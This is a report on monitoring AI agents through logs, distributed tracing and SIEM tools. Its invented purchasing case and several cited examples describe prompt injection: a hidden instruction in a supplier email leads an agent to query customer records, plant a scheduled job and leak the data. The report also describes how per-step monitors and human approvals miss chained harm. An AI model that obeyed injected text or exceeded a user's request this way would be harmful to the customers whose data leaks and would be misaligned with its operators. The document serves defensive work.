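# Reading AI agents' actions across several systems as they happen: logging, tracing and security monitoring

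## Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools and act on what they return. A tool might be a search engine, a mailbox, a customer database or a command line. Companies use agents to write code, answer mail and prepare reports. A single request may take an agent through several company systems, each of which keeps its own log. Security teams read those logs to check whether an agent is doing what someone asked it to do, ideally while it is still working.

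They already do this for people and for ordinary programs, and much of their equipment predates agents. An ordinary program follows paths that a developer wrote in advance, but an agent's next step depends on the text in front of it, which may have come from a stranger a second ago. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compare an agent's instructions to source code that is created only at run time, so nobody can predict what the agent will do by inspecting the program beforehand.

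### The agent loop

Zheng and colleagues divide an agent into three parts: the model; a framework of tools that reaches files, networks and other systems; and a control loop that passes text between the two. The model only produces text, so it affects other systems only when the surrounding software carries out its requests. That software is therefore the natural place to keep a record.

Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The software carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user. Everything between the user's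 message and that reply counts as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

A tool call is a small structured message. In Bolin's example, it holds the name of the tool (a shell, which runs commands), the arguments (a command that prints a file, and the folder to run it in) and an identifier for the call. The output is returned with the same identifier, so anyone who can see inside the loop can match a request with its result. The operating system that runs the command receives the command and the folder, but not the identifier.

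The prompt serves as the agent's working memory but is a poor long-term record. When it grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item only the provider's servers can use, so the full sequence survives only if the software has also logged it. The model's reasoning can be just as hard to recover. In Bolin's example, it arrives as a brief summary beside an encrypted block. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for monitoring what an agent's programs do, notes that with some providers the user's log contains the agent's actions but none of its reasoning.

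### MCP, sub-agents and hidden instructions

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that saves developers from writing a separate connector for every pair of agent and tool. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*. MCP's main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

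Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes which components communicate with each other. The agent runs in an application called the host, which creates clients. Each client connects to exactly one server, which provides access to a particular system such as a database. The host keeps the whole conversation, while servers receive only the context they need and should not be able to "see into" one another. This is sensible containment, since someone who takes over the database server learns nothing about the mailbox. But it also means that nobody can tell from one server's traffic what the agent did before calling it.

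The July revision went further and removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) explains that to link one call to the next, a server must issue a handle, an ordinary string such as a shopping-basket number, which the model includes in later calls. Each request does include the name and version of the calling software. The sample in the release post gives "my-app", version 1.0, which identifies the application but not the person or task behind the call.

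The same specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that clients log tool use for audit. An application can therefore conform to MCP without keeping an audit log.

An agent can also delegate part of its job, and some of its authority, to a sub-agent. Zheng and colleagues monitored six coding sub-agents sharing one repository and were left with 3,153 events even after their software merged related ones. Several sub-agents may be copies of one another, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifying each instance, since an identifier for the type of agent or the model would not distinguish them.

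Much of what agents read comes from outsiders, such as web pages, attachments and supplier emails. The model receives this content in the same prompt as its instructions and may fail to distinguish the two. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent obeys them. Microsoft describes a scenario in which an email agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent treats the text as trusted and forwards sensitive documents to people who should not have them. The usual health metrics stay normal because no component has failed.

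### What a security team works with

The basic unit is the event. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is "any observable occurrence in a network or system". Logins, file writes and tool calls are all events. A log is the sequence of events that one system records, usually one per line, with a time, an account, an action and a result.

Logs of AI systems can include prompts, model responses, tool calls, tool outputs, timestamps and error codes, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Some agent software also links the records of one run into a trace. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging schemes commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep the agent's reasons or the permissions under which it acted. The schemes preserve the connections between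 one agent or component and the next inconsistently.

An action that appears in a log may still be impossible to reconstruct. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a database call whose log entry omits both the query and the data returned. An auditor can tell from the entry that the call took place, but almost nothing else about it.

Security teams copy logs into a SIEM (security information and event management system) so they don't have to check each system separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how a SIEM collects log data from across a network, compares it with a baseline of normal activity, applies rules, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. An analyst then decides whether the alert matters. Much of the work is making the logs comparable, because one source labels a field "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress",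 and clocks run in different time zones. If a company forwards logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers, the SIEM has no logs from the other two.

Rules that are too lax miss real incidents, but the Australian centre considers it more common for rules to fire too often. Analysts then overlook the real alert or reach it late, which the guidance calls alert fatigue.

SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives the example of an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day, which would need 750 hours of work daily, or nearly 94 analysts working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each. The paper also cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security operations centres could not keep pace and nearly half of all alerts were never investigated. A vendor sponsored the paper, which argues for bringing AI into these centres, so the figures deserve some caution. In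 SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which had 444 respondents, 79% of centres used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. An agent that can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn adds its events to the analysts' queue, so a record of an action is weak evidence that anybody looked at it.

### A purchasing agent and five log lines

Suppose a company has given its purchasing department an agent. (The case is invented, and so are the log lines.) On a Monday afternoon an employee, M. Keller, asks the agent for a summary of one supplier. Five things follow:

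1. The agent reads an email from the supplier, which contains a hidden instruction.
2. It queries 400 customer records.
3. It saves a file to a shared drive.
4. It commits a scheduled job to a code repository.
5. The next morning a job runner, the program that carries out scheduled jobs, uploads the file to an outside address.

Each step is permitted for the identity that performs it. Keller is allowed to read her mail, and she can look up customers because purchasing checks deliveries against their orders. The agent does both with her access token, a credential that stands in for her login. It saves the file and commits the job under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. The runner uploads under its own identity.

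Five systems record the five steps like this:

```
MAIL        2026-09-14T14:02:11Z user=m.keller op=read msg=7f31 from=supplier status=ok

DATABASE    14/09/2026 16:02:38 | M.KELLER | SELECT | customers | rows=400 | OK

DRIVE       {"ts":1789394585,"actor":"svc-purchasing","event":"create",
             "path":"/shared/summary.csv","bytes":61440}

REPOSITORY  4be19c2 svc-purchasing Mon Sep 14 16:04:20 2026 +0200
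            "add scheduled job" jobs/sync.yml

RUNNER      Sep 15 04:30:00 runner-07 id=runner job=sync op=upload
            dest=files.outside.example bytes=61440 result=ok
```

The mail system records times in UTC, and the database records them in local time, which is two hours ahead. The drive records times as seconds since the start of 1970. The runner also uses UTC but does not label it. When all the times are converted to one time zone, the first four steps take just over two minutes, from 16:02 to 16:04 on Monday, and the upload happens at 06:30 on Tuesday.

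Someone comparing the lines might notice that the runner uploaded exactly as many bytes as the service account had saved. There would be little reason to investigate any single line on its own, except perhaps the last.

### What it means to read such a chain

For a security team, a chain of actions is interpretable when an observer can tell which agent is acting, what it is doing, on whose authority, why and with what effect. AI researchers also use the word interpretability for work that looks inside a model's neural network to explain how it arrives at an output. As Zheng and colleagues point out, such work does not connect the model's reasoning with what then happens to files, accounts and networks.

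The five lines fall well short of this standard. They cover the "what" reasonably well: a read, a query, a new file, a commit and an upload. They give three different names for the "who", none of which is the agent's. None of them records Keller's request, which is the only authority for any of these actions. The reason for steps 2 to 5 is in the body of message 7f31, but the mail log kept only the message's number. The agent's own log, if its software keeps one, may well contain both the request and the email, but it ends on Monday, when the agent sends Keller her summary.

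Proposals for better records would put these facts in one place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that each action record connect the original request, the scope of permission, the tool call, the data it touched and the time. In the opinion piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, adds a record of what the agent took in before it acted. Without that information, which in the purchasing case is the email, an investigator can list the actions and still not know what prompted them.

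### Three meanings of "real time"

Vendors and researchers use "real time" loosely, which matters because what an observer can still do about a chain of actions depends on when they understand it.

In the strictest sense, "as they happen" means before an action takes effect. The software holds a tool call until a rule, another model or a person approves it. MCP's recommendation that a human be able to deny calls is an example. For Keller's agent, this would mean stopping the customer query before the database returned any rows. When an agent makes hundreds of calls in a turn, nobody will review each one carefully, so this kind of control has to be used selectively.

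In a looser sense, "as they happen" means while the chain of actions can still be interrupted, when some have taken effect and others have not. The commit on Monday and the upload on Tuesday are nearly fourteen and a half hours apart, so an analyst who understood at midnight what the scheduled job would do could still delete it. The file would still be on the shared drive, where it should never have been, but it would not have left the company.

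In the loosest sense, "real time" means after the fact but soon enough to limit damage. Once the file has gone, the team can still remove the job before it runs again, disable the service account and warn the 400 customers. According to the Australian guidance, a SIEM helps in both of the later senses, by helping teams step in before an event becomes an incident and act quickly once it has. Goli cites a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which monitoring picked up unusual outgoing data and the team contained the incident within an hour. He contrasts this with an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency concerned received notice on 10 September, twelve weeks later, which is too late to count as real time in any of the three senses.

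Defining real-time scanning by the model's execution can mislead when an agent's actions take effect after its run ends. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* treats scanning as real-time when it happens during the model's execution, a natural choice for researchers who study single runs. Keller's agent finished its run on Monday afternoon. A scanner that monitored only the run would have had about two minutes to flag a problem, and would have stopped before the file went out.

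## Why a chain of permitted steps is hard to read

An analyst who has all five log lines from the purchasing case on Tuesday morning still has to work out that they belong together, and that together they amount to a leak. The argument that this is hard rests on five premises:

1. Whether a step is harmful can depend on the steps before it.
2. Separate systems record the steps, often under separate owners.
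3. Most of those records omit the request that caused the step.
4. The same request can produce different actions on each run, so fixed patterns age badly.
5. Agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review.

If all five premises hold, no single record is enough to show whether something is wrong, few people can see all the records, and a rule written after one incident may miss the next. But the premises vary in strength, and some are much older than AI agents.

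### Harm that no single step contains

Reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may be leaking them. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses this example to define a situation in which every action looks safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety property. A monitor that judges only the email can't detect the problem, because the agent read the credentials in an earlier step.

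Most of the purchasing case fits this description. Saving a 61,440-byte file to a shared drive is routine unless the file holds 400 customers' records, and the only sign of that is the earlier query. The commit looks routine unless someone knows which file the job will pick up. The upload fits less well, because an unfamiliar outside address is suspicious on its own. It would look ordinary only if purchasing exchanged files with that address every day.

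The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the harm depends on how the authority an action uses compares with the authority the user granted. Keller asked for a summary of one supplier, which gave the agent no reason to read 400 customer records. A permission check tests what her account is allowed to do, which is much broader than what she asked for.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how often a live agent causes harm of this kind. They gave Qwen3-30B, a small open-weights model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the total was capped. The agent exceeded the cap in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none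 of the harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the cap, even with no guard. The task was synthetic, so the 22 in 60 figure does not estimate how often this happens in companies, but the results show that checking each step separately can miss a violation that adding up the disclosures would catch.

### Separate records under separate owners

In many companies, the IT department would run Keller's mailbox, a data team would run the database, and engineers would run the repository and the job runner. Each group can vouch for its own log. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) describes an agent that reads documents, queries an issue tracker, scans chat channels and posts a summary. Every step is authorised and logged, but the log formats are incompatible and records from different runs are mixed together.

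A SIEM helps only with logs the company can obtain. When agents from different organisations interact, each organisation can log its own side, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody can join the records without shared infrastructure. If an agent wrote the supplier's email, the start of the chain is recorded in the supplier's logs, which Keller's employer has no right to read.

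Records can also be incomplete because of cost or because different parties hold the data. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that even a bank willing to pay for it would find the data spread across parties that do not share it.

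### Records without the request

If Keller had queried the customer table herself, the database would have written the same kind of log entry. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems often log an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they log the user's own action.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the result an attribution gap, meaning that the calls are authenticated but nobody can trace them to a task that a human authorised. The link to that task can disappear even when every hop carries a valid identity, because agents along the way may drop or summarise the original request. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

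Mishra and Sharad argue that an investigator cannot, in general, recover the link afterwards from timing and context. Suppose Keller had given the agent two tasks on Monday, the supplier summary and a check on late deliveries, and the agent had worked on both at once. Because the records don't mark which task an event belonged to, every log line would be the same whichever task the customer query was part of. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from the logs whether the query for 400 customers was part of the delivery check, where it would be unremarkable, or the supplier summary, where it would be alarming.

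The worked example in Mishra and Sharad's paper has a small error, since its two alternative groupings contain the same three events, but the proof does not depend on the example. They conclude that software has to label each event with its task when the event happens. Those labels still would not show why the agent acted, because an action caused by a hidden instruction would appear under the task that was running at the time.

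### The same request on another day

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that agents repeating a task called tools in a similar order but varied more in the arguments they passed, such as search terms and dates. The study ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, and scored the similarity between pairs of runs from 0 to 1. Similarity in tool order averaged 0.87, based on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, relative to the length of the longer sequence. The share of arguments that two calls had in common averaged 0.69, and fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous.

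A rule about the order of tools would therefore hold in most reruns of these tasks, while a rule that requires particular arguments would fail more often. Most of the variation in arguments was harmless in Yagubyan's tasks, but arguments matter to a security team because they include the number of customers in a query and the destination of an upload.

These tasks were short and the models are now old. Runs of longer tasks seem to diverge more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended in different strategies. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that a small difference in what a tool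 returns can change the next decision and all later ones.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on real business software and reset it to the same state before each run. On one task, the same model scored zero in one run and about two-thirds of the available points in another. Results varied most on tasks that crossed several applications, like those this report covers.

Narrow monitoring filters are therefore brittle. Zheng and colleagues note that a filter written for one command fails when the agent reaches the same outcome with another. A rule against scheduled jobs named "sync" would catch a repeat of Monday's events and little else. A rule that purchasing's service account should never commit scheduled jobs would stay useful longer, because it depends less on the steps the agent takes.

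### More actions than anyone can review

Speed and volume matter more when agents change things than when they mostly read them. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a rise from 27% to 65% in the share of "action" tools between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure is from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which catalogued 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. Stein used a language model to sort them by whether they let an agent perceive (read data), reason (analyse it) or act (change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email). Human experts agreed with this classification 81% of the time.

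The 65% is the share of action tools after Stein weighted tools by package downloads to estimate use. Without weighting, only 36% of the published tools were action tools. He could match downloads to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and a download counts an installation, however often the agent then calls the tool, if at all. The data also leave out connectors that chatbot companies build in and servers that run remotely. Stein warns that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. They are good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things, with browser and computer control accounting for much of the rise, but weak evidence about how often agents do so inside companies.

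Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

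Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% within a session makes it hard to believe that a person approving each step will notice the bad one.

Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that they examine a sequence of steps more closely than each step alone. Approval prompts usually show only individual steps, and any problems users miss add to analysts' existing backlog of alerts.

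### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what an agent was asked or meant to do and the low-level events that a system records. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent whose user wants it to tidy up some code. The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and plants a backdoor instead. The agent's software logs a successful call to run a script, while the operating system logs a shell writing to a file.

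Suppose Keller's agent prepared its scheduled job in the same way, by running a script. The two logs might contain these lines:

```
AGENT SOFTWARE     2026-09-14T14:04:18Z  tool=execute_script  status=success

OPERATING SYSTEM   2026-09-14T14:04:19Z  process=bash  op=write  path=jobs/sync.yml
```

The agent software's log records that the agent ran a script and that the script finished without an error, but not what the script changed. The operating system's log records that a shell wrote jobs/sync.yml, but the line would look the same if a developer had done it. An agent can also return success codes throughout and still do harm, as Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, points out in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*.

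Putting the two lines next to each other helps, since the events are one second apart, but someone must still decide whether writing that file has anything to do with summarising a supplier. For some requests this is hard to judge. An agent told to find and fix a bug in a login system may legitimately open dozens of files, compile code and run tests. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file deletion that looks the same whether it follows from a user's instruction or from poisoned content the agent retrieved. Interpreting the chain therefore requires joining the records and then judging the result against the request. Tools such as AgentSight attempt both.

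### Security teams already follow human intruders

Analysts have long pieced together intrusions in which a person moves from one system to the next. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that companies already use SIEMs and behavioural analytics to investigate outcomes that result from many human actions. An employee who misuses her own access is a closer precedent, because each of her actions is permitted. Harm from a combination of permitted steps is therefore an old problem, and so are scattered logs. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, also accept that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons agents are.

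The biggest change is where an investigator has to look for the cause of an action. Li and colleagues argue that in ordinary software, an investigator can often work out the logic behind a call from the call itself and the sequence of functions that led to it. An agent may act because of something it read or a memory it stored in an earlier session, so the action can come long after its cause.

When investigators suspect an insider, they can ask what that person wanted. Keller wanted a summary and got one, so her intentions don't explain what happened after the agent read the email. Whoever wrote the hidden instruction intended the customer query, but that person never logged in to anything, so there is no intruder's session to follow across systems.

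### Hard limits instead of reading

Another reply is that companies should stop trying to interpret chains and instead make the dangerous ones impossible. Observation means recording actions and working out what they amount to, while enforcement means deciding whether an action goes ahead. Assaraf explains the case for enforcement well. A system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce one, so he wants a separate policy check between the agent and its tools. The model cannot override this check, which is based on the agent's identity, the target and the sensitivity of the data. It lets an approved read through, may require approval for a write, and can block a destructive action.

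This would have worked well in the purchasing case. If the job runner had been able to upload only to a short list of approved addresses, the file would have stayed inside the company and nobody would have needed to connect five log lines. Limits can also account for earlier steps, as Pandey and colleagues' running total did. Anyone who can set such a limit should do so before hiring analysts to read logs.

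This becomes a problem when an agent needs the same capability for its legitimate work. If purchasing sends order files to suppliers through an outside exchange, that exchange has to be on the approved list. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a network rule that lets an agent reach the payment system but does not determine which payments it may make. A company can write finer rules, but stricter controls have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Assaraf found that requiring human approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly useless during incidents. Rules also cover only the failures that somebody foresaw, which is why Srikumar and Nguyen want monitoring as well.

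Pandey and colleagues also identify a harm that no check on a single run can catch without false alarms. They imagine an assistant that may share when its user is free but must not reveal why she is busy. In one case a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other case the same slot is a confidential interview, and it offers slot 11. Both slots are free and both offers are permitted. Yet the choice depends on the secret, so someone who sees enough offers could learn something about it. The policy that forbids this compares two runs, *a* and *b*:

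```
if    low(a) = low(b)   and   D(hi(a)) = D(hi(b))
then  α(obs(a)) = α(obs(b))
```

Here *low* is the task and other ordinary inputs, *hi* is the sensitive context the agent may read, and *D* picks out the part of that context it is allowed to use, in this case which slots are free. *Obs* is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the features that matter to the policy, such as the slots it offers. If two runs differ only in sensitive context the agent isn't allowed to use, its disclosures should match in those features.

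The condition always holds when a run is compared with itself, so every run is compliant on its own. Any alarm from a monitor that sees one run at a time is therefore a false alarm. If the monitor has to avoid false alarms, it can't raise any.

Tests on nine language models were broadly consistent with the proof. When the models were asked to approve the steps one by one, eight never blocked the leaking run in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times, about as often as it blocked harmless runs. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight models caught the leak every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials. None of the six published guardrail designs the researchers surveyed compares runs, though they did not run the designs' code.

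Even an analyst who reads one chain perfectly, from the request to the last effect, would also miss this leak. Pandey and colleagues' best remedy is to prevent it by producing the disclosure from the permitted information alone, so that the secret cannot influence it. Their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no such leak in 80 episodes, so the problem may be rare in practice. The more common reason to keep reading chains is that a leak can leave through an approved exchange, by the same route as an order file.

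### Prompts and reasoning that a human intruder would not leave

Agents ought to be easier to read than people in one respect. A human intruder rarely leaves a written account of what he was told and what he planned to do next, but an agent's software handles its instructions, everything it reads and every tool call it requests as text. Most analysts would understand Monday's events in minutes if they had Keller's request and message 7f31.

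Usually only the operator, the person or company that runs the agent, has the text. Chocron and colleagues describe what each party can see when an agent uses a vendor-hosted model. The operator controls the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. The vendor can see the model calls and the account that made them, but not what the agent then does elsewhere. The affected service can see the actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, but not the prompts or the vendor account. Neither the vendor nor the affected service can link the model calls to the actions alone, as Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered in July 2026.

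Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the session and account behind an agent. An authorised investigator places a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference number, in content the agent is about to read. The vendor then searches its logs for that string within a narrow time window. The method requires the vendor's cooperation and an agent that is still active, so it is better suited to an ongoing incident than to a leak discovered a month later.

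Keller's employer runs the agent and owns the systems the agent used, so if it kept the agent's log, it can compare the request and the email with the other records. The model's vendor may hold Monday's prompts but has nothing from Tuesday, when the job runner uploaded the file without calling a model. The owner of the outside address has a record of 61,440 bytes arriving from a job runner, with no sign that an agent was involved.

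## Joining the steps into one trace

Engineers had to connect records from separate systems long before they had agents. One click in a web shop may involve a dozen services, and when the page loads slowly, someone has to find out which one caused the delay. Distributed tracing helps by attaching the same identifier to every record of one request. For an agent, it could label each action, as it happens, with the run it belongs to. The five log lines in the purchasing case lack such a label.

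### Spans, parents and a header

A span is a record of one operation, with a start, an end and its own identifier. It also holds the identifier of its parent, the operation that caused it. All spans that share a trace identifier make up one trace, and because each span points to its parent, software can draw them as a tree.

Inside a single program this is simple bookkeeping. When the program calls another system, it has to send the identifiers along with the call, which engineers call context propagation. On the web they travel in a header, a line of metadata at the front of a request. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* gives the W3C's `traceparent` header as the default in OpenTelemetry, the open-source project behind much of today's tracing software. (The W3C is the web's main standards body.) When Keller's agent queries the customer database, its software might send this line:

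```
traceparent: 00-8c1f0b7e5d2a4936b7c40e91fa3d6258-d4072ac95be81f63-01
```

Hyphens separate four fields:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 digits are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the run.
- The next 16 digits identify the span that is making the call.
- `01` is a set of flags. Here it means that the sender is keeping its record of this trace.

The database's software reads the header and creates a span with a new identifier, the same trace identifier, and `d4072ac95be81f63` as its parent. If it then calls a third system, it puts its own span identifier in the third field of the header it sends. The header contains no user, task or permission. The records are joined only later, when both systems send their spans to a common store.

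Some older systems expect other headers. Uptrace lists separate formats for Zipkin, Jaeger and AWS X-Ray, and a service that reads only one of those will ignore `traceparent` and start a new trace. Software can send several formats at once to avoid this. Where no suitable tracing library exists, Google Cloud says the application must pass on the context itself.

### Logs and metrics beside the trace

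OpenTelemetry collects logs, metrics and traces. A log entry records that the query of 400 customers happened. A metric is a number measured over time, such as customer queries per hour, and this query would raise Monday afternoon's count by one. Metrics take few resources and would reveal an agent that made 400 separate queries, but they are nearly useless for detecting one query that returns 400 rows. A trace shows that the query came after an email and before a new file, in a single run of the purchasing agent.

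Logs can join a trace if software writes the trace and span identifiers on every entry. Someone has to set this up, even within one program. Sentry's *Your OTel spans, our errors* describes an error-reporting tool that ran in the same process as OpenTelemetry but had no connection to its spans until an add-on added the identifiers to each error. The purchasing company's database would need a similar change. Without it, the company would have a trace, but the audit log would still attribute the query to M. Keller without showing which run it belonged to.

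### Common names for what an agent does

Identifiers show which spans belong together, but analysts also need the fields to mean the same thing in every system. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for operations and their attributes. Its conventions for generative AI include three kinds of span that matter most for reading an agent's run:

| Operation | What the span covers | Main attributes |
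|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One call to a model | Provider, model requested, model that answered, amount of text in and out, reason the model stopped |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent or sub-agent | Agent's name, identifier and version, conversation identifier |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name; arguments and result only where privacy policy permits |

The first two rows follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The third follows *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database vendor Greptime.

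An `invoke_agent` span is marked either "internal", for an agent that runs inside the calling program, or "client", for one on a remote service. An analyst should check the marking, because a remote agent's steps appear in the trace only if the remote service also sends spans and continues the trace.

MCP needed its own conventions. Greptime explains that the agent and the MCP server used to produce separate traces, with nothing to connect them. Under the conventions, the agent's side creates a client span for each tool call and the server creates a server span. When both sides pass on the trace context, the server's span appears beneath the client's. The attributes include the tool's name, the MCP method, a request number and a session identifier. MCP's July revision removed protocol-level sessions, so servers that follow it have no such session to report. If other software already records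 the tool call, the MCP library should add its attributes to the existing span so that the call doesn't appear twice.

OpenTelemetry warns that the text of prompts and answers is likely to contain personal data, and the conventions leave it out unless the operator opts in. The default trace of the purchasing run would therefore include a customer query, but not the number of customers or the email that prompted the query. These spans also have no standard attribute for the person who authorised the run.

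Products have begun to use the conventions anyway. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reports that Honeycomb, a monitoring company, supports version 1.40.0. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform in October. The feature, which is in public beta, lets developers send spans from Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools they already have.

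### Are the conventions final?

Business Tech Navigator reports that OpenTelemetry has released a stable version of the generative AI conventions, but Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, disagrees. Wang reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* agrees with Wang.

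OpenTelemetry's own pages also support Wang. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, written before the move, lists the status as Development and says a transition plan will be provided before the conventions become stable. The notice that replaced it, *Moved*, directs readers to the new repository and mentions no stable release. The report of a stable version is therefore probably wrong, unless the release came after Wang checked in late August. The report may stem from a different milestone. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared the whole project ready for widespread production use in May, but that doesn't mean the field names for AI are stable.

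Attribute names are still changing, which can break detection rules. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the provider attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A rule that searches for the old name won't match the new records, usually without producing an error message. OpenTelemetry also asks existing software to keep sending the older names until someone switches it over, so one company may receive both. Greptime still considers it reasonable to build on the conventions because the main concepts have settled. That seems right, provided the security team tests its rules after each upgrade.

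### The purchasing run as a tree

Suppose Keller's agent reaches the mail system, database, drive and repository through four MCP servers, and all four continue the trace. Monday's run would then look like this, with identifiers shortened to four digits and times in UTC:

```
TRACE 8c1f...6258   Monday 14 September 2026

SPAN  PARENT  START     SECONDS  OPERATION
5e90  -       14:02:08    138    invoke_agent purchasing-agent
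11a8  5e90    14:02:08      3    |-- chat
27c4  5e90    14:02:11      1    |-- tools/call read_message         (agent)
4d19  27c4    14:02:11      1    |   `-- tools/call read_message     (mail)
3b6c  5e90    14:02:12     26    |-- chat
d407  5e90    14:02:38      2    |-- tools/call query_customers      (agent)
08ea  d407    14:02:38      2    |   `-- tools/call query_customers  (database)
70f2  5e90    14:02:40     25    |-- chat
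6f38  5e90    14:03:05      1    |-- tools/call create_file          (agent)
c593  6f38    14:03:05      1    |   `-- tools/call create_file      (drive)
9ad5  5e90    14:03:06     74    |-- chat
b85e  5e90    14:04:20      1    |-- tools/call commit_file          (agent)
1f7a  b85e    14:04:20      1    |   `-- tools/call commit_file      (repository)
e21b  5e90    14:04:21      5    `-- chat
```

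The trace groups all four steps under one run of the purchasing agent, which none of the log lines named. Analysts don't have to reconcile three time formats, and the parent column would place the database's span under the right call even if the database's clock were a minute slow. An analyst who knew that Keller had asked for a supplier summary would probably question `commit_file`, because a summary doesn't require changes to a code repository.

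The trace identifier can also serve as the task label that Mishra and Sharad wanted software to attach to each event, as long as each request gets its own trace. If Keller had put the supplier summary and the delivery check in one message, the two tasks would have shared an identifier and the customer query would have been as ambiguous as before.

All four tool calls have the same parent, span 5e90. In tracing, a span's parent is the operation that called it, so the tree records that the agent made each call. It doesn't record whether the email the agent read at 14:02:11 led to the query it ran at 14:02:38. These spans would look the same if Keller herself had asked for all 400 customers.

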